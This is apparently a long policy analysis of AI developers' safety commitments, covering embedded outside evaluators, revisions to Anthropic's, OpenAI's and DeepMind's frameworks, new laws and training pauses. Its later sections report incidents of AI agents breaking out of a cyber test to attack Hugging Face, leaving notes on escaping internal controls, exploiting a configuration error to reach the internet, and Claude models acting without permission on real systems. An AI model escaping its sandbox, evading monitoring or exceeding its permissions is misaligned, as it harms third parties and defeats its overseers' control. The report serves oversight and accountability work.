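| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and bars results about internal-only models |

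NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. This matters for dual-use risk because SecureBio knows most about biological weapons, while METR specialises in what AI systems can do on their own. SecureBio also needs permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

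Anthropic's promise to give the evaluators access rates as "kept". The access excludes model architecture, which is a real limit, but many employees presumably can't see everything either. It is too early to rate the promise that the evaluators would verify the company's commitments and report incidents. METR's November study doesn't settle this, because McCandlish described it as separate work that had begun well before the embedded programme.

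OpenAI's promise rates as "kept in weaker form". Transluce, an external evaluator, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a training process that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

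The agreement also limits Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees. OpenAI has approved certain staff to talk to Apollo, and if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

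Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI cited the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He thought the pilots plausibly met the accord's terms, which seems right because the accord requires much less than Altman promised.

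### Conflicts of interest and unequal power

METR has disclosed several conflicts of interest. Its *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its reviews but accepts free use of the companies' models (access and tokens). METR says this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. It also shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some METR staff on one project had close personal relationships with people at AI companies. METR says it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

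Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable personal ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, says the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A strict rule against personal ties could exclude many of the people able to do the work. Money is a smaller problem for METR than it might be for others, because donors promised it about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

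Some other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Its first embedded partner, announced in mid-September, was the consulting firm Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products to companies under a separate partnership. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but a harsh review could still damage a partnership that it profits from. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may help make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not well placed to review them independently.

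Developers also have more leverage than outside evaluators. They can refuse access or offer it on worse terms, so an evaluator that objects may have no model to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this. OpenAI supports a bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

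Employees may be reluctant to talk to evaluators even if the rules allow it. Before OpenAI named its assessors, it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI's list of approved staff could matter even more, because employees who are not on it would be less likely to talk to evaluators.

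### How much the tests can show

Even an evaluator with ideal access would have imperfect tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks results are becoming less accurate as researchers move from testing single models to many agents together. The Hugging Face investigators encountered this problem, and Greenblatt said they lacked good methods for understanding what a large group of agents was doing.

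Models' growing ability to recognise tests makes external review harder. Longer access helps because evaluators can look at records of how a model behaved in training and everyday use, when there may have been fewer signs of a test. This is the best argument for embedding evaluators with the developer instead of sending them a finished model a few days before launch.

The results still have some value. Mallen believes there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not pursuing long-term goals beyond the task at hand when they break the rules. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, considers evaluation results some of the best available evidence about safety but finds the field's transparency "quite poor".

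### Security, confidentiality and speed

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access to unreleased models, because every outside organisation that can use one gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. The risk of theft is a good reason for evaluators to work on the developer's own computers, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce will at OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why they should speak only to approved employees.

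Confidentiality is harder to resolve because the evidence about a model's risk may also be a trade secret. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had become more open during the talks. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. The roadmap argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company, which can use it to withhold almost anything about how it trains a model. Anthropic's agreement handles this reasonably well by letting METR publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

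OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That makes sense for a way around a model's safeguards, which criminals could use at once, but less sense for a finding that the company misjudged a risk, because customers may need to know before they start using the model. AEF-1 recommends 20 business days (four weeks) for testing, so a developer that wants to avoid a delay has to bring evaluators in well before the model is finished.

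### From a finding to a postponed release

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but neither METR nor any other private evaluator can stop a launch. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing won't change companies' behaviour on its own. She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty on companies to fix what evaluators find.

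Publicity gives evaluators some influence. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's account of its own progress at an inconvenient time for the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gyges therefore goes too far in denying that METR can be a meaningful check, though it can be one only as long as Anthropic continues to give it access.

At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings directly to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can also take disagreements over access or redactions to the committee. This partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, which would otherwise keep a warning about an unreleased model inside the company until launch. But the arrangement only works if the committee is willing to act on the evaluators' evidence when OpenAI's managers disagree with it,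 and the public might never learn that the committee had received a warning.

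## How safety frameworks were revised and what the law now enforces

Companies can also avoid a conflict between a safety framework and a release by rewriting the framework. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised theirs too. Some changes replaced rules that had not worked, while others removed a promise shortly before the company would have had to keep it. The wording has mattered more since January 2026, when California began requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

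### Anthropic's original promises

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level. It also promised to work out tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The first commitment depended on the second, because without those tests Anthropic could not tell whether a model had reached ASL-4.

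Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. The company promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to stop. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

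But the same document compared the system to "building the airplane while flying it" and set out a procedure for changing it. The board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect. Careful readers therefore knew that the details would change but had little reason to expect Anthropic would drop the pause.

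The table compares the most important clauses that developers later changed.

| Company and date | Old clause | New clause | Was the old clause about to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test models every three months, with a sixfold safety margin | Test every six months, with no fixed margin | It already applied, and Anthropic had missed a deadline by three days |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | Adoption of the safeguards may depend on what other developers do | DeepMind had not announced that any model had reached a threshold |
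| Anthropic, March 2025 | Define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Reconsider all thresholds whenever a model needs stronger safeguards | Yes: Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 seven weeks later |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Deploy only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly: OpenAI gave its first "High" biological rating three months later |
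| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes every insider who can get access to systems that process the weights | Yes: Anthropic first applied ASL-3 eight days later |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause or restrict models that lack the required safeguards | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors are demonstrably careful | Not yet, but harder thresholds were getting closer |
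| Anthropic, May 2026 | Novel weapons threshold: significant help to expert-backed teams | The model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Possibly: Anthropic released Mythos 5 two weeks later |

### Testing rules, ASL-4 and insiders

The October 2024 changes followed a review of the policy's first year. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits several shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the promised safety margin, which was meant to give warning before a model trained with six times as much effective computing power became dangerous.

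The three-day delay made no practical difference, and Anthropic's explanation that frequent deadlines led to rushed testing is believable. The safety margin is an even better example of a clause that didn't work, because nobody could predict a model's abilities that precisely. But the revision made compliance harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the dates can tell whether a company tested within three months, while the new requirement that a model be "sufficiently far" from a threshold depends on the company's judgement.

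The change to the ASL-4 promise is harder to defend. When Opus 4 launched in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 without meeting its 2023 promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and cited the October 2024 revision. But the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the decision to drop the promise to 31 March 2025. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in neat levels, which is sensible because a model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate AI research.

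In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic named the abilities it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. It left the safeguards themselves to "a future update", promising to describe them before training or deploying any model that reached those thresholds. In version 3.0, Anthropic abandoned lists of required controls for future models as too rigid, so the full ASL-4 standard never appeared in the policy. Anthropic could have dropped the levels and still published warning tests for each of the next thresholds.

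The best available rating for the ASL-4 promise is "revised before it applied", but even that is generous because the promise concerned training, and a model released in May was probably well into training by the end of March. Outsiders can't tell whether the model's test results had already triggered the old requirement. Anthropic also gave poor notice of the change. Its website summary included the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the promise it replaced, which readers could find only in a linked markup of the changes.

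In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrowed its standard for preventing theft of model weights. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process the weights, but it excluded anyone who had such access or could request it. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that its main biological worry was large numbers of people getting unrestricted answers, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. But a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unrestricted model. Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, so it looks more like a retreat than the testing changes do.

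### The end of the pause pledge

If Anthropic could not protect a model adequately, even with temporary measures, version 2.2 still required it to withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. Anthropic also had to pause training of comparable or stronger models until its security was good enough.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations if others don't. It still promises to delay development and deployment when it has a significant lead, or when every relevant competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will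 make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

Neither condition is likely to be met often. To count as leading, Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. In June 2026 it expected many companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which would make such evidence hard to find. The other condition requires strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information. In Version 3.0, Anthropic also does not promise to manage its finances so that it can afford a pause, a significant omission given that it has since committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing.

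The old pledge does not seem to have been close to forcing a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out its first threshold for automated AI research, but that threshold required only ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. The next research threshold called for protection against theft by states, and version 3.0 lists a similar level of security among the recommendations that Anthropic can't promise to meet alone. The pledge would therefore probably have become hard to keep eventually.

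Anthropic did add some stricter procedures. It now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. For the most capable models, it must also get an external review if the public version of the report omits important evidence. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve it, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026, version 3.2 let the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

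Later changes were mixed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a public risk report. The fully unredacted version previously went to all staff with regular clearance, but the policy now requires only that at least 200 employees receive it. Anthropic said some material had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

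The timing of threshold changes was also awkward. Anthropic's May revision made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons harder to cross by requiring more ability from the model, but easier to cross by lowering the harm required from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse. Two weeks later, the company released Mythos 5, which it found very hard to place on this threshold. Anthropic had almost certainly begun testing Mythos 5 when it changed the wording.

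The July revision concerned automated AI research. Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. METR later judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision, had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this difficult to define. This threshold also determines when an external review is compulsory and when the two remaining promises to delay apply, so a small change in the definition can postpone several obligations.

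### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it. Anthropic had one in a footnote by version 2.2 of its safety framework. If another company passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

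OpenAI described its original framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as a "living document". It released the second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April. That version included a competitor clause, which drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, to use the clause the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

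These conditions make OpenAI's clause considerably stricter than one that let it lower its standards just because rivals had. The announcement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its standards. But OpenAI decides whether the other three conditions hold, and the requirement to stay more protective than the rival demands little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

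Google DeepMind made a broader change in February 2025. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In the new version, it presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the industry.

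The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025, already included a comparison with rival models, so Meta didn't need to add a competitor clause. The framework's most serious threshold covered a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. As rival models become more dangerous, a new Meta model is less likely to meet that description, even if it gives an attacker just as much help.

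Each clause is understandable for one company, but together they are worrying. If every developer's caution depends on what the others do, the least careful one can lower the standard for everyone, and no developer has a clear duty to act first.

### Learning or retreat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him and a reader's reply asking where he had called the policy empty beforehand. At least one critic had raised similar doubts before Anthropic rewrote the policy, in a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. The comment argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to make one. The Future of Life Institute has also concluded that developers are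 retreating from their commitments.

Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote the primer on if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

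Karnofsky is right about version 2.2, which has a footnote on competitors, but the 2023 text supports him much less. The only exception it mentioned was for an extreme emergency, and it explicitly ruled out other companies' dangerous models as an excuse. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic could have said its promise was conditional if it had meant that, and for the original version that argument is stronger than Karnofsky's.

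Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to study the best models. This is a serious argument, especially if the pause would be long and rivals are close behind. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and added a narrow exception with OpenAI's conditions, to use only if a reckless rival appeared. Instead, it removed the general duty and would still delay in only two cases.

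A hard pause also gives a company's staff a strong motive to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the threshold that would stop their work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for removing the pause. Removing it may make staff more honest about the risk, and Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. But an honest warning is much less useful if the company can publish it and carry on. Independent testers could reduce the same incentive without removing the pause.

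The timing of a revision is the best evidence of whether a company has learned that a rule is unworkable or is retreating from a commitment. A company that has learned this can usually explain the problem long before the rule becomes hard to follow. Anthropic's reasons for dropping the sixfold margin pass this test, because prediction was difficult whatever the next model could do. The insider exclusion fails it, because Anthropic had almost 20 months to notice that its security standard was too broad, but narrowed it eight days before using it.

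Whether a developer announces and explains its revisions also matters. Anthropic has done this better than most developers by publishing dated versions, marked-up comparisons and a changelog that explains most changes. Outsiders can criticise its revisions in such detail partly because it publishes so much. A company that quietly stopped following a vague policy would deserve more criticism than Anthropic, even though it would attract less.

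Anthropic mostly strengthened its rules on reporting and review, while loosening those that could stop a model. That pattern fits a company that still wants outside scrutiny but no longer wants to bind itself. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as version 3.1 of its framework made clear, and it did pause some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026. But customers and governments can't plan around a pause that is left to the company's discretion.

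### What the laws require

California's SB 53 is the first American law to give safety frameworks legal force. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. The law defines such a risk as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

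The law also requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could still have dropped its ASL-4 promise under this rule, but doing so with little explanation would have been harder. Companies remain free to choose their own thresholds and weaken them later.

Only California's attorney general can sue under these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter a large developer, though it could lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its safety promises.

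New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped that ban from the final version, which made the law much closer to California's. Illinois' SB 315 takes a similar approach, requiring companies to publish a framework and follow it.

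The European Union's rules go further because a regulator can examine the substance. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to send their framework and reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample based mainly on the Code, shows how a company might turn these commitments into steps for identifying, analysing and accepting risks.

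The Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of a full year's turnover would be about $2 billion, which is enough to influence a launch decision. But the company still assesses its own risks first, and the regulator needs enough expertise to challenge that assessment.

Older laws may also apply. In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, warning that the company may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. California's attorney general has since sued.

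### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first to get a "High" rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or hiding their abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

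OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Based on tests and the views of its internal experts, it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

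The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also says the new model can take on "long-running tasks". This makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept without a better test. It doesn't prove that the model had long-range autonomy, since a model can finish a long programming job without being able to operate unsupervised for weeks.

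The critics' reading of the framework is also at least reasonable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 version, had described cyber as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. According to Nolan, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI wrote them and had almost ten months to clarify them before the release.

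This commitment is rated "cannot be verified" because whether OpenAI kept it depends on unclear wording and on an ability that OpenAI can't measure directly. OpenAI deserves little benefit of the doubt, because it could have fixed or disclosed both problems earlier. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the law did not quickly settle the question either.

### Whether legal force makes promises vaguer

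A company that faces fines for breaking its own rules has a reason to write fewer and looser ones. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston described SB 53's standard as very low: companies adopt a plan of their choice, change it as needed, and don't violate or lie about it. Under such a law, a company that promises four weeks of outside testing takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" testing.

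Anthropic's version 3.0 partly fits this worry. Released eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, it describes many of the company's safety plans as public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic also calls the policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A developer can therefore write a narrow document to comply with the law and a more ambitious one for the public. If a promise appears only in the public document, California may have trouble enforcing it as part of the developer's legal framework.

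But the law probably wasn't the main cause. Anthropic explained its rewrite in terms of competition, and it had already loosened its framework before SB 53 existed. OpenAI wrote its ambiguous cyber clause in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed the law. Politicians can weaken requirements too. Fortune reported that some members of the European Parliament objected when a draft of the EU Code changed testing for disinformation risks from a requirement to something companies could consider.

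The law may also discourage some kinds of vagueness. An unclear clause is useful to a company while only the company interprets it, but it creates legal risk once a prosecutor can argue for a stricter reading. OpenAI's lawyers now have a good reason to make the next version of its framework clearer, though they could do that by writing in the less strict reading. Legislators could limit this by setting minimum safeguards themselves, as New York's original ban on unreasonably dangerous releases would have begun to do.

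## Decisions in which keeping a commitment cost money

The fines in California's law are too small to hold a large developer to its safety framework. The potential loss from waiting while a rival goes ahead probably matters more. The game below is only an illustration, and its numbers represent each company's profit, leaving out any harm to the public.

### A game with two developers

In a hypothetical case, two developers have each promised to hold back a model until it has better safeguards. If both hold back, each earns 8. If one ships alone, it earns 10 and the other earns 3. If both ship, each earns 5. Both earn more if they both hold back than if they both ship, but each gains 2 by shipping, whatever the other does. The promise therefore works only if breaking it costs more than 2, perhaps through fines, lost customers or staff who resign.

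| One developer's choice | Profit if the rival holds back | Profit if the rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 3 |
| Ship, when breaking the promise costs nothing | 10 | 5 |
| Ship, when breaking it always costs 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Ship, when breaking it costs 3 only if the rival held back | 7 | 5 |

If breaking the promise always carries a penalty of 3, holding back is the better choice in both columns. But a developer that faces this penalty alone could earn 3 while a rival that promised nothing earns 10. A competitor clause, shown in the last row, protects the developer from that result by removing the penalty for shipping if its rival has shipped too. Each developer then does best by copying the other.

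Neither developer knows in advance what the other will do. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back earns 3 + 5*p* on average and shipping earns 5 + 2*p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A developer that is 60% sure that its rival will hold back will therefore ship. If the rival reasons the same way, each earns 5 instead of the 8 it would have earned if both had held back. With a competitor clause, restraint depends on what each company believes about the other, so reliable information about rivals becomes valuable.

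### What a delay costs

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of one recent quarter's revenue. If the share was the same in the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $1 billion a week from models that new.

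Delaying a launch by a week would cost much less than that, because most customers would keep paying for the previous model. But some would switch to a competitor, and prices are falling quickly. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Anthropic would also still have to pay its fixed computing bills during a delay.

OpenAI is under similar pressure. It told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and would reach $70 billion by year-end, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

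The table lists six decisions to hold back a model or pause work on one.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Did an earlier promise require it? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the first Claude private, 2022 | Concern about speeding up AI progress | About a year | No | On sale since early 2023 |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Partly | Largest run restarted on 28 August; Astra released on 3 September |
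| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Unclear | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in safety tests | Permanent for this version | Only a general one | Successor released on 17 November |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training, summer 2026 | Claude models acted without permission on real systems | Several weeks | No | Mostly resumed by 31 August; unclear for the rest |
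| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### The first Claude

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* says the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude a few months later, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

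No incident or earlier promise forced Anthropic to wait, since it did not publish its first safety framework until September 2023. The decision is therefore unusually good evidence of voluntary restraint, though that evidence comes from Anthropic's own account. Anthropic was about a year old and may also have lacked the staff and computing power to serve the public. Nobody can calculate what waiting cost, because if released earlier, Claude might have become the first hugely popular chatbot or attracted little notice.

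Anthropic said it eventually released Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It had held Claude back while it might have been the first to release such a model, and released it after a rival had done so. That was reasonable, because keeping Claude private did much less to slow the race once ChatGPT was out, but a developer with a competitor clause would have done the same.

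### OpenAI's two training pauses

The events that led to OpenAI's first pause began in May and June 2026, while it was training several research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments, but a message board emerged anyway. In July, agents running on one of these models broke out of a cyber test. They attacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026).

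OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller experiments and work on customer products continued.

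OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Axios reported that Astra's training run used more than 100,000 chips. If 100,000 chips stood idle for two weeks, the lost computing time would be worth about $100 million, assuming $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI takes in almost $2 billion every two weeks, based on its annualised revenue of $50 billion. The idle chips would therefore be a fairly small expense, and OpenAI could have used many of them for other work. Losing customers to a faster rival would be more serious.

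OpenAI also now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools for its stronger models, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them. If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The extra computing is better evidence of a change in priorities than a two-week pause, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it after public attention fades.

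OpenAI's safety framework required only part of the slowdown of Astra. OpenAI explained that a model at the "Critical" cyber level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing those concerns, but it had not given a launch date beforehand, so the length of the delay is unknown.

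Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so its rating cannot explain everything OpenAI paused. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not just a reaction to the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI would have had strong reasons to stop even without a safety framework. Its agents had just broken into other organisations' computers, and a second attack while it was investigating the first would have added to its legal problems.

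Another security failure followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's findings that agents could escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and cut off internet access, then restarted training on 1 October.

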